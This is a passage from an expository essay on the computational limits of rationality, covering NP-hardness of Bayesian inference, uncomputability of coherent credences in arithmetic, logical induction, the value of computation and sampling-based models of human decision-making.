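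Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating probabilities in Bayesian networks to a guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard. To see how a rough answer can be as hard to find as an exact one, suppose we add one more coin to the 138 and connect the coins to a light. The light comes on if the extra coin lands heads and the claim is true, or if the extra coin lands tails and the other 138 all land heads. If someone sees that the light is on, how likely is it that the extra coin landed heads?

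If *k* rows of the truth table make the claim true, the answer is *k*/(*k* + 1). This is 0 if the claim contradicts itself and at least one half if it does not, so an estimate guaranteed to be within 0.2 of the answer would show whether the claim is consistent. Simulating the coins and looking only at the runs where the light comes on does not help, because the light comes on only about once in 7 × 10<sup>41</sup> runs if the claim is contradictory.

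Some psychologists have suggested that the brain avoids the computation exact Bayesian inference requires by approximating it. In *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (2011), Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij objected that approximation alone does not solve the problem, because approximating the hard cases can also take exponential time. They did not deny that brains might approximate, but they recommended that psychologists identify restrictions on the problems people face, such as limits on how densely the variables are connected, and prove that the calculation is manageable under those restrictions.

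A good decision might not require even an approximate probability. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026, preprint) analyses choices directly. The decision can be as simple as the screening case, with two states, two acts and a known base rate. The difficulty comes from the evidence, because the agent knows the process that produces a signal but is not told how probable each signal is in each state. An investor, for example, may know how a company's accounts lead to its published report without being told how probable each report is in each state.

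Liu proves that no polynomial-time method always picks the best act in such cases, unless one act is best in every state, in which case the agent can ignore the signal. Liu constructs a signal that favors one act if more than half the rows of a truth table make a formula true, and another act otherwise. Choosing the best act therefore requires determining whether most rows make the formula true. The result assumes that P differs from PP, a class that contains such majority problems. This is a safer assumption than that P differs from NP, because PP contains NP.

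An agent who picks the wrong act when two are almost equally good loses very little, so Liu also considers methods that only have to come close to the best expected utility. Liu measures how close they come as a share of that best value, which requires every utility to be positive. Adding 20 to each utility in the screening case gives 70 for treating a woman who is ill, 10 for treating one who is healthy, and 20 for not treating a woman, whether or not she is ill. A doctor who treats everyone then gets at least half of the best available expected utility, whatever the test shows.

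Liu proves that, unless P equals NP, no deterministic polynomial-time method can guarantee more than half after every signal. The figure means little, since adding 100 to the utilities instead of 20 would raise it to 90%. But for any zero point that keeps all utilities positive, guaranteeing more than the doctor could get by always doing the same thing is intractable unless P equals NP.

This holds even when there are only two signals, because one of them may be hard to interpret and the doctor has to do well after both. The task is easier if she only has to do well on average and is allowed a small chance of choosing a bad policy. She can simulate the test many times for ill women and for healthy women, count how often each result appears, and apply Bayes' rule to the counts. A very rare result may never appear in the simulations, but mistakes about it hardly affect the average.

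If a test has two possible results, Liu's formula implies that about 1.2 million simulated tests for each group are enough for a 95% chance of finding a policy that earns at least 99% of the best average utility. A computer could run them quickly if the test is simple to simulate. The 99% requirement is stricter than it looks when the illness is rare, because a doctor who never treats anyone already earns at least 97.6% of the best average utility.

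The number of simulations needed grows in proportion to the number of possible signals, so the method is useless for a report with 138 yes-or-no entries that can occur in any combination. Liu proves that in general no polynomial-time method can guarantee a better average result than ignoring the signals, even if the method is allowed to fail occasionally. The proof requires a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, but the security of several encryption systems already depends on that assumption.

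### How often do hard cases arise?

These theorems are about worst cases. If P and NP differ, no method can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem quickly, but most instances that people meet may be easy. Liu says that the results do not make every signal hard to interpret. Engineers routinely use programs that check the consistency of formulas with thousands of propositions, and many formulas with 138 propositions take these programs less than a second. Cherniak's figure therefore measures how long truth tables take and is a poor guide to how long a typical consistency check must take.

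An agent must be right in every situation to be perfectly rational, so in principle a few hard cases are enough to make her imperfect. But her imperfection would be of little interest if those cases came up only in textbooks.

Some computationally hard problems come up in practice because people create them on purpose. Widely used encryption systems depend on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. A number's factors follow logically from the number itself, so a logically omniscient agent would know them and could read the secret messages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes numbers of about 400 digits that nobody could be expected to factor with any equipment now available. Factoring may not be NP-hard, and a suitable quantum computer could do it in polynomial time, but perfect rationality would require present agents to solve factoring problems that they cannot solve.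 Liu raises the possibility that someone might design ordinary disclosures in a similar way, so that readers with limited computing power could not extract the information that matters to them.

Other cases are hard only for certain methods. For example, 12 pigeons obviously cannot fit into 11 holes without at least two sharing. Written out in logic, the claim that they can uses 132 propositions, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution, the method behind many automatic theorem provers, needs proofs of the impossibility whose length grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. Two years later Samuel Buss showed that in a different proof system the length grows only polynomially, so a reasoner who gets stuck may need a better method more than a faster machine.

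People also reduce the computation by dividing up their beliefs. Cherniak describes human memory as a filing system from which a person can bring only about six items to mind at once. Suppose she sorts 138 propositions into 23 files of six and checks each file separately. She then needs only 23 × 64 = 1,472 truth-table rows. But only 345 of the 9,453 pairs of propositions are in the same file, and she will miss any contradiction between propositions in different files.

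People can miss useful inferences in the same way. At least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that molds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures and that a clear spot means bacteria are not growing. They did not consider that molds might release something that stops bacterial growth. Cherniak suggests that they had stored the first fact with what they knew about laboratory contamination and the second with microbiological theory. He argues that a mind with a large memory and slow search needs to divide its memory in some such way, even though this leads to mistakes like this one.

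No one has ruled out that P equals NP. If it does, consistency checking and every other problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time, though the methods might be useless in practice, since *n*<sup>1000</sup> is also a polynomial. Liu's result about always choosing the best act could still hold, because P might equal NP and still differ from PP. Some planning problems are hard whether or not P equals NP. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play in chess, generalized to boards of any size, takes exponential time.

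If P and NP differ, then no general method whose computation grows only polynomially with the size of the problem can give an agent coherent credences on every question, or a good choice after every signal. The theorems concern growth, so they do not determine how many beliefs are too many for a particular agent. She may still reason perfectly about many small or well-structured problems. The screening problem is one of these, so the computation that hard cases require cannot explain the gynaecologists' errors.

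## What no amount of computation can deliver

A truth table for 138 propositions would take absurdly long to fill in, but it is finite, so a computer with unlimited time could finish it. Perfect rationality also makes demands that even this computer could not meet. They come from logical omniscience, the requirement that an agent believe everything that follows from what she believes.

This requirement is one of the axioms of probability theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives a version for sentences, in which every logical truth has probability 1. An agent who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must then be certain of every theorem, because "if these axioms hold, so does this theorem" is a logical truth.

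### A bet on a digit of π

The American statistician Leonard Savage, who did much to develop the theory of personal probability, saw how strange this is. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of π is a 7. Most people would pay about $10 for it, since they have no reason to favor any of the ten possible digits. But the digit follows from the definition of π, so a coherent agent has a credence of either 1 or 0 that it is a 7, and she pays either up to $100 or nothing. She would have to compute the digit to know which, and Savage objected that this would waste money if the computation cost more than she could win. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox.

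Someone who pays $10 for the ticket even faces a sure loss of the kind used to argue for the rules of probability. If the digit is a 3, the ticket cannot pay out, and a seller who has computed the digit takes the buyer's $10 at no risk. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* (2016) that a bookmaker can do this to anyone who lacks a logical fact that he knows. It seems harsh to call the buyer irrational because the seller has done more arithmetic.

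Her uncertainty about π also differs from uncertainty about a hidden coin, because she can work out the digit just by thinking but can't work out how the coin landed that way. Scientists also learn by reasoning about what they already know. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory when Einstein showed that general relativity explained the discrepancy, and physicists counted this as strong evidence for his theory. A logically omniscient agent would have seen the connection as soon as she considered the theory, so she could never have discovered later that an old observation supported it.

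The British statistician I. J. Good had recognized the problem by 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence for reasoners with limited powers. He later called probabilities that change through reasoning alone "evolving" or "dynamic". A chess position, for example, has only one result under perfect play, but a player with two minutes to think might reasonably give White a 60% chance of winning and revise that figure as she looks further ahead.

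In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking replied to Savage that the problem was not specific to π. He proposed redefining possibility. Roughly, a claim is possible for a person if she does not know it to be false, and she has to be certain only of the logical truths she knows. Bets then count against her only if they lose money in every case that is possible for her. The $10 ticket passes this test because, for all she knows, the digit is a 7. If she computes the digit and finds a 3, a 7 is no longer possible for her, and her credence in it drops to zero.

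Hacking's rule allows for ignorance, but it permits too much. Someone who has not computed the digit could, for no reason, be 99% confident that it is a 9, as long as her credences in the ten digits sum to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues object that such proposals leave open what a person's credences should be before she finds a proof.

### The halting problem

Any digit of π can be computed in a finite time, but some problems have no general method of solution. The standard example, which Alan Turing found in 1936, is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program would eventually stop. Running a program confirms that it stops, if it does, but a program still running after a year might stop the next day or never. For example, a program could test the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. It would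 stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and nobody knows whether it is. If some program H solved the halting problem, a programmer could write another program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. If it would, D runs forever, and if it would not, D stops. Given its own text, D would therefore stop if and only if it did not stop. This is impossible, so H cannot exist. The halting problem is uncomputable, meaning that no program can solve it in every case, however long it runs.

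### Credences in arithmetic

A similar argument shows that no program can compute perfectly rational credences in arithmetic. Assume that arithmetic is consistent, and suppose that a program C, given any arithmetical sentence, returns a credence of 1 if arithmetic proves the sentence and 0 if arithmetic refutes it. For sentences that arithmetic neither proves nor refutes, which Gödel showed must exist, C may return anything from 0 to 1. It may round its answers, as long as the error is less than a quarter.

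Say that C accepts a sentence if it returns more than one half, and otherwise rejects it. C then accepts every theorem and rejects every refutable sentence. Now let D be a program that takes the text of any program *p* and does the following:

1. It writes down the arithmetical sentence "*p*, given its own text, stops and prints 0".
2. It runs C on that sentence.
3. It prints 1 if C accepts the sentence and 0 if C rejects it.

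D always stops, because C always returns a credence. If D prints 0 when given its own text, the sentence about D is true, and arithmetic can prove it by retracing D's run step by step. But C accepts every theorem, so D must have printed 1. If D prints 1, the sentence is false, and arithmetic can refute it in the same way, so C rejects it and D must have printed 0. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so C cannot exist.

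Logicians express this by calling the theorems and the refutable sentences computably inseparable, which means that no program can sort every sentence into two groups, with all the theorems in one and all the refutable sentences in the other. The proof does not use the rule for adding probabilities, so an agent that gave up that part of coherence would still have the problem. The problem also does not depend on the sentences that arithmetic leaves open, because any program that returns a credence for every sentence is badly wrong about at least one that arithmetic can settle. D's run is finite, so anyone patient enough could check it.

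A program can avoid such mistakes if it sometimes returns nothing. It could search through all possible proofs, answering 1 if it finds a proof of the sentence and 0 if it finds a refutation. When neither exists, it searches forever, and the agent who relies on it never gets a credence.

### Learning from experience

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published a comparable limit on prediction as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. For any program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and returns a probability that the next bit is 1, we can construct a sequence in which the next bit is never the one given the higher probability. The next bit is 0 whenever the program gives 1 a probability above one half, and 1 otherwise.

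Laplace's rule of succession is a simple example. It adds one to the number of 1s so far and divides by the number of bits so far plus two.

| Bits so far | Probability that the next bit is 1 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

The sequence alternates, so it is easy to continue, but Laplace's rule never assigns the correct next bit a probability above one half. After 20 bits, it has assigned the actual sequence a probability of less than one in a million.

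A better program would look for alternation, but Putnam's method would then produce a different sequence that defeats it. Each of these sequences is computable, because anyone who has the predictor can generate the sequence by running it and choosing the opposite of each bit it predicts. Every computable predictor therefore fails to learn some computable sequence, even though another program could predict that sequence perfectly.

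Putnam's argument counts against an ideal stronger than coherence, that a rational agent should eventually learn any pattern a program could generate. It does not show that these predictors are incoherent, and subjective Bayesians allow any coherent prior, including one that can never learn a simple alternation.

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that meets this stronger ideal. It gives every program that could be generating the sequence a starting weight of 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, where *L* is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. It then discards the programs whose output conflicts with the bits so far and predicts with the rest. If a 50-bit program generates the sequence, the predictor gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 2<sup>−50</sup>. It can therefore give the correct next bit a probability of one half or less at most 50 times, however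 long the sequence continues.

By Putnam's argument, no computer can run this predictor exactly. If one could, some program of fixed length *L* would generate the sequence that defeats it. The predictor would then give the correct bit a probability of one half or less at every step, but it can do so at most *L* times. The practical obstacle is the halting problem, because computing the predictions requires determining which programs will ever print another bit. Running more programs for longer gives better approximations, but there is no general way to tell how good they are.

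### Credences as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set a standard that a computer can meet. Their reasoner starts with any credences and revises them every day, while a slow process of deduction produces theorems. By day *n*, for example, the process might have produced every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters.

"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's credences as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a credence of 0.5 means that she will buy or sell shares at 50 cents. Traders are programs that look for mistakes in these prices. The time a trader takes to plan its trades may grow only polynomially with the number of days. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible winnings grow without limit. A loss or gain counts as possible if the theorems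 published so far have not ruled it out.

Suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 10. By then the trader has risked $5, and from then on it gains 50 cents every day. A reasoner is called a logical inductor if she meets the logical induction criterion, which requires that no trader of this kind can exploit her.

This demand is weaker than the one in the usual betting argument. It allows the seller who knows one digit of π to win $10 from her once. To exploit her, he would need a quick method of beating her prices again and again.

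Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable procedure meets the criterion. Each day it combines a growing collection of traders into one, then looks for prices at which the combined trader can make at most a tiny profit. Such prices exist because the traders' orders have to change continuously with the prices. For example, suppose traders are betting on the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If they could buy at any price below 50 cents and suddenly switch to selling at 50, no price would balance their orders. If they have to switch gradually, they neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

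A series of sentences, one for each day, recreates Putnam's construction if each is true exactly when a logical inductor prices it below 50 cents that day. The inductor cannot predict on the day whether the sentence is true, and its prices for these sentences approach 50 cents, as if they were coin tosses.

The criterion also implies that every price must eventually settle. If the price of a sentence kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 forever. The price of a theorem approaches $1, the price of a refutable sentence approaches zero, and in the limit the prices obey all the rules of probability. These limiting prices are a set of credences of the kind that no program can compute, although a program can compute the prices on any given day.

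A logical inductor also learns patterns before it can prove them. For example, a program might always print 0, 1 or 2 but take much longer to run as its inputs grow, with no general proof that it never prints anything else. The claim that it prints 0, 1 or 2 on the *n*th input is easy to write down, but checking it might take until day 2<sup>*n*</sup>. The inductor's credence in the *n*th claim on day *n* still approaches 1, because otherwise a trader could keep buying these claims cheaply and waiting for them to pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough earlier ones.

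A logical inductor's credence that a digit of π is 7 approaches 10% for increasingly remote digits, provided no efficient method can predict the digits better. This partly fills the gap in Hacking's proposal. A reasoner who was 99% confident of a 7 at every remote position would lose money without limit to a trader who sold her shares that pay out only if the digit is 7. But the logical induction criterion does not prevent her from being 99% confident about one particular digit.

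### How long is long enough?

The criterion does not restrict a logical inductor's credences on any single day. The inductor could set every credence to zero on day 23, including its credence in 1 + 1 = 2, or have absurd credences for the first billion days, and still meet the criterion. This is because traders can make only a finite profit from a finite run of bad prices.

A particular logical inductor may do much better than that, but no program can calculate in general how long it will take. If one could, it would give, for any theorem and any price below $1, a deadline after which the theorem always costs more than that price. We could then test whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking whether the sentence misses its deadline for 90 cents, 99 cents, 99.9 cents and so on. If the sentence is a theorem, the search finds a proof. If it is not, its price settles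 below $1, so it eventually misses a deadline. This test would distinguish theorems from all other sentences, but no program can separate them even from the refutable ones.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) says that logical inductors learn from experience "given enough time to think", but no program can work out in general how much time is enough. The 2016 paper describes the procedure's running time as "abysmal". The procedure also does not decide what to think about, so its user cannot direct it to a question that matters, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

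Some ideals of rationality cannot be reached even with unlimited computing time. The logician Haim Gaifman proposed that as a reasoner confirms more and more instances of a general claim, eventually covering all of them, her credence in the claim should approach 1. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no computable procedure can approach credences that satisfy this condition, are coherent even in a weak sense, and avoid certainty about claims that can be neither proved nor disproved. Logical inductors give up Gaifman's condition.

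In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended this approach from credences to choices. Their agent faces a long series of decisions. Roughly, it has to keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis about how to earn high rewards, and follow the ones that earn as much as they predict. When a bet depends on digits the agent cannot predict, it learns to value the bet at its average payoff, which is how most people would price Savage's ticket. This result also concerns the long run, so it does not guarantee that any particular choice will be good.

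### Finite agents and finite problems

The theorems do not rule out a program that returns the right credences for every sentence a person considers in her life. She considers only finitely many sentences, and for any finite list, some program could contain a table of the right credences.

Correct entries for the table exist, but someone has to find them, and the theorems rule out a general method for doing so.

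The table also takes up memory. A program that solves the halting problem for every program of up to *n* bits must itself be at least roughly *n* bits long. A programmer could extend a much shorter one to find every program of up to *n* bits that stops, run them all, and print the first number that none of them prints. The extended program would still be under *n* bits, so it would print a number that no program of its length prints, which is impossible. A computer with a million bits of memory therefore can't hold enough information to solve the halting problem for every program of two million bits.

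Putnam's construction also works on a finite scale. If a predictor takes one second per bit, an opponent who knows the program and has slightly more than a second can run it and choose the other bit every time. This might happen in a guessing game, but it does not happen in weather forecasting. The predictor's best defence is to guess at random, which gets half the bits right on average.

The objection holds for decisions made under a deadline. A doctor with ten minutes to decide has no reason to care whether an exact answer would take 20 billion years or forever, and many exact answers are already out of her reach because the problems are NP-hard. Uncomputability matters more to the idea that faster machines will eventually become perfectly rational. In arithmetic, a machine that runs for longer can get closer to ideal credences, but there is no general method for finding out how close it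 is.

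## How accuracy is traded against computation

Savage asked whether decision theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and for a single step of thought it can. Suppose a $10 ticket pays $100 if a remote digit of π is a 7, and a buyer who has not computed the digit considers all ten possibilities equally likely. If she decides at once, her expected gain is $0 whether or not she buys. If she computes the digit first, she has a 10% chance of finding a 7, buying the ticket and gaining $90, and otherwise she keeps her money. Computing the digit raises her expected gain to $9, so she should do it if it costs less than $9.

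The value of computation is the expected value of the best act after a further step of thought, minus that of the best act now, minus the cost of the step:

$$\text{VOC} = E\big[\max_A EU_{\text{after}}(A)\big] - \max_A EU_{\text{now}}(A) - \text{cost}$$

A step of thought has value only if it might change what the agent does. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a certain digit is 7, and the buyer can compute the digit but otherwise considers all ten digits equally likely. If the ticket cost $5, she would gain $5 on average by buying it without computing the digit. Computing it first would raise her average gain to $9.50, because she would buy the ticket only if the digit was 7. The computation would therefore be worth $4.50, before accounting for the time and effort it takes. If the ticket cost $100, computing the digit would be worth nothing, because she could not profit even from a 7.

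Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a broader definition of a computation's value in 1991. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains it, the value is the improvement expected from doing the computation and then continuing to think in the best way, minus a penalty for all that thinking. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop and act. The one-step version is easier to calculate, and *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) uses it under the name "meta-myopic". This version can go wrong when a single step is useless but several together would help.

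### How many samples?

Suppose an agent must choose between two options and can compare them by running quick mental simulations, or samples. Each independent sample points to the better option with probability 0.7. A right choice earns 100 points, a wrong one earns none, and each sample deducts 2 points. The agent draws an odd number of samples and follows the majority. With three samples, the agent has a 78.4% chance of choosing correctly, which is the probability that all three point to the better option (0.343) plus the probability that exactly two do (0.441).

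| Samples | Chance of being right | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 70% | 2 | 68 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 6 | 72.4 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 10 | 73.7 |
| 7 | 87.4% | 14 | 73.4 |
| 9 | 90.1% | 18 | 72.1 |

Five samples are best. Two more would raise her accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, which is worth 3.7, but would cost 4. The best number depends on the stakes. She should draw 23 samples if a right choice paid 1,000, and just guess if it paid less than 10.

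An agent who looked only one step ahead would do worse. After one sample, a second would either agree with it, and she would keep her choice, or disagree, and she would be back to an even chance. Her overall chance of being right would still be 70%, so the second sample has a value of −2. She therefore stops with a net value of 68, even though two more samples together would have been worth taking.

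She can also do better than five by deciding as she goes. If the first three samples agree, the last two cannot change the majority. By stopping as soon as either option has three votes, she makes the same choices with 3.9 samples on average instead of five, and her net value rises to 75.9. A rule that waits until one option leads by a set number of votes is better still:

| Lead required | Chance of being right | Average number of samples | Net value |
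|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1 | 68 |
| 2 | 84.5% | 3.4 | 77.6 |
| 3 | 92.7% | 6.4 | 79.9 |
| 4 | 96.7% | 9.3 | 78.0 |

This rule takes few samples when the early ones agree and more when they conflict. But to choose the right lead, the agent has to know how reliable her samples are. If they were right only 55% of the time, waiting for a lead of three would take 8.8 samples on average and net about 47, less than she would get by guessing. The best rule is usually harder to find than this one. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that working out the best sequence of computations is itself intractable.

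### Anytime algorithms

An anytime algorithm has an answer ready whenever someone interrupts it, and its answers tend to improve the longer it runs. For the travelling salesman problem, an algorithm that starts with any route and keeps swapping cities whenever a swap shortens it has a usable route from the beginning. Bellman's method for the same problem is not an anytime algorithm, because it has no complete route until its last stage.

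*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) gives the example of someone who draws numbered balls from an urn, puts each one back, and remembers the highest number so far. The numbers run from 1 to 10, and a 10 comes up on about 2% of draws. Her highest number averages 4.9 after one draw, 8.3 after 10, 9.3 after 35, and 9.8 after 100. If each draw takes 0.02 off her score, she should stop after about 35, with a net score of 8.6. Going on to 100 would lower it to 7.8, because the extra draws take off more than they add.

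A designer who knows how much is lost by waiting can use these averages to decide how long to let the algorithm run. Anytime algorithms are also useful when nobody knows the deadline, because one that is interrupted early still gives an answer, though a worse one.

### Speed and accuracy in people

People who answer quickly tend to make more mistakes. Psychologists often explain this with sequential sampling models, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until the balance in favor of one option reaches a threshold. The required lead in the second table is such a threshold. Raising it from one to three increases accuracy from 70% to about 93%, but the decision takes more than six times as long. Someone in a hurry can lower the threshold and accept more errors.

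Choices also take longer when there are more options. According to the Hick–Hyman law, the average response time is

$$RT = a + b\log_2(n+1)$$

where *n* is the number of options, *a* is the time needed to make the movement, and *b* depends on the difficulty of the task. Going from 3 options to 7 therefore adds as much time as going from 7 to 15. Earlier models could produce this pattern by assuming that people take whatever time they need to stay equally accurate. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, showed that the same pattern appears if an agent takes the number of samples that maximizes its earnings per unit of time. Their agent becomes less accurate as the options multiply, and so do people when experimenters leave them free to choose their own speed.

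### When one sample is enough

Vul and colleagues wanted to explain a puzzling result from an experiment by Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum, in which people estimated quantities such as the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the best Bayesian estimate from the real distribution of baking times. But individual answers were spread out much like the distribution itself, as if each person had based their answer on one or a few remembered cakes. Critics argued that someone who relies on two samples is not doing Bayesian inference in any useful sense. Jacob Bernoulli had calculated that it would take more than 25,000 samples to be "morally certain" of a probability.

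An agent can choose well without knowing a probability precisely. In the model that Vul and colleagues analysed, one of two options is right with probability *p*, and each sample favors that option with the same probability. The task is like predicting the next toss of a bent coin, so if *p* is 0.7, even an agent with unlimited samples is right only 70% of the time. With one sample, it is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), with three about 61%, and with five about 63%.

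The people who looked for patterns in Simon's random sequence of X's and O's also scored 58%. On this account, they based each guess on one sample, although always guessing X would have been more accurate and taken less thought.

The case for few samples is stronger when each decision is new. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%, an action takes one second, and a sample takes a tenth of a second. Right choices earn $1 and wrong ones cost nothing. In 100 seconds, the agent can expect the following:

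| Samples per decision | Decisions made | Share right | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% | $50 |
| 1 | 91 | 66.7% | $61 |
| 3 | 77 | 70% | $54 |
| 5 | 67 | 71.4% | $48 |

Perfect knowledge of the probabilities would make the agent right 75% of the time, so the first sample provides two thirds of the possible improvement over guessing. Further samples leave less time for other decisions. Vul and colleagues found that if a wrong choice loses as much as a right one earns, one sample is best when an action takes less than about ten times as long as a sample. They speculated that a ratio near ten was reasonable for most psychology experiments.

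More samples are worth taking when each requires little time or effort, when there are many options, and in some decisions about amount or distance. For example, careful aim is worthwhile for someone throwing a paper ball into a bin across the room, because it can make the difference between hitting and missing. She has no reason to aim carefully if the bin is just below her hand, or if she is throwing from the top of the Empire State Building into a bin on the street.

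If people think more when thinking is more valuable, they should use more samples when more is at stake. Researchers tested this by estimating the effective number of samples in 25 earlier studies from how often participants chose the option that was more likely to pay. The estimate rose with the stakes, with a correlation of 0.61 on logarithmic scales (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). The studies differed in other ways, so the stakes may not have caused the whole difference. The estimates also rely on the assumption that people sample, but people who simply take more care when the prize is larger would produce the same pattern.

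Deciding from one sample can be disastrous when a rare outcome is terrible. A Russian roulette player who imagines a single spin of a six-chamber revolver will overlook the bullet five times out of six, and one who imagines three spins will still overlook it 58% of the time. Vul and colleagues suggest that people might avoid this by imagining extreme outcomes more often than they occur, which would also lead them to overestimate how common such outcomes are.

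The analysis also assumes that each sample comes from exactly the right distribution, and the authors acknowledge that producing one may take a lot of calculation. In the puzzle about 138 coins and a light, the light may come on so rarely that nobody could wait for a single relevant run, so needing only one sample wouldn't help. Another method needs less computation. It starts from a guess and adjusts it in small steps, but someone who stops adjusting early will stay too close to the first guess, which may be a source of the bias called anchoring.

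### Putting a price on information

Counting samples requires some idea of how the agent thinks. Ortega and Braun proposed a more general model that describes only how much thinking changes the agent's choices. She starts with a default policy *p*<sub>0</sub>, which gives the probability that she would choose each option without deliberating. She then moves to the policy *p* that maximizes

$$EU(p) - \frac{D(p, p_0)}{\beta}$$

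Here *EU*(*p*) is her expected utility under the new policy, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far that policy departs from the default:

$$D(p, p_0) = \sum_x p(x)\,\big[\ln p(x) - \ln p_0(x)\big]$$

The divergence is zero if the two policies are the same and grows as she concentrates on options she would rarely have chosen by default. The penalty for divergence shrinks as the number β increases. The best policy multiplies the default probability of each option by *e*<sup>β*U*</sup> and then scales the results so that they sum to 1.

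With pay-offs of 1 and 0 and an even default, this gives:

| β | Chance of choosing the better option | Information cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.79 |

At β = 3 she could choose the better option every time, but that would raise her expected utility by only 0.05 and the deduction for computation by 0.06. As β grows without limit, she approaches perfect rationality. Her choices also depend on her default. If habit alone led her to the better option only 10% of the time, she would choose it 69% of the time at β = 3 instead of 95%.

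*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a random search that lets the agent make the same choices without solving this equation. She draws options one at a time from her default policy until she accepts one. At β = 3 in the example, she always accepts the better option and accepts the worse one about 5% of the time. She needs 1.9 draws on average and ends with the better option 95% of the time. This is a form of satisficing with a somewhat unreliable standard. The search takes no longer with a million options than with a hundred if the same share of them are good.

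### Does the cost term measure computation?

The logarithm in the computation term follows from a few assumptions. Ortega and Braun assume that the computation needed to narrow down the options depends only on how likely the remaining set was beforehand, that reaching a less likely set takes more computation, and that narrowing in stages takes the sum of the computation for each stage. Halving eight equally likely options to four, then two, then one therefore takes three equal units of computation, or bits.

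They also give a physical argument. Compressing a gas of one molecule into half its volume takes a minimum amount of work at a given temperature, and halving the volume again takes the same amount. A physical device must change its state to store information, so changing what an agent knows or intends should also take work. But they acknowledge that a coin, a door and a train can each store one bit and take very different amounts of work to switch. The parameter β has to account for those differences, and the argument does not determine its value.

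The model's information cost is not always proportional to search time. Finding one particular option takes about 10 bits among 1,000 options and about 20 among a million. If the options are in order, the agent can halve the list with each comparison, so she needs about 10 comparisons in the first case and 20 in the second. But if she draws them at random, she needs on average 1,000 times as many draws in the second case, while the information cost only doubles. In the random search that Ortega and colleagues describe, the cost is proportional to the logarithm of the average number of draws.

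Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty*, address this difference between search methods by suggesting that the divergence may represent the minimum resources any method needs. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) defends the divergence as a proxy for resource use because any resource an agent uses must increase with the information it processes.

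That defence works better for comparing different amounts of thinking about one problem than for comparing different problems. Suppose someone can choose one of ten tickets, each of which pays out on a different digit. Picking the winner takes about 3.3 bits whether the digit is the third decimal of π or the 10<sup>100</sup>th, but the third is quick to work out and the 10<sup>100</sup>th is out of reach. Encryption raises the same difficulty. *Entropy Measures vs. Algorithmic Information* (2009) points out that a public key and an encrypted message together contain all the information in the original message, but a reader with limited computing power cannot extract it.

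The divergence also ignores how similar the options are. Suppose a shopkeeper's default is always to charge $10. The penalty is infinite for charging either $11 or $100, because the default gives both prices a probability of zero. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) makes this criticism and replaces the divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the options are. The penalty for moving from $10 to $11 is then much smaller than for moving to $100, but the Wasserstein distance does not measure computing time either.

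Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between their information costs and the time and memory an algorithm needs "is not known". Researchers can still estimate β from behavior and use the model to describe how choices vary with effort, but they cannot use it to predict how long a computer would need to reach a given accuracy on a new problem.

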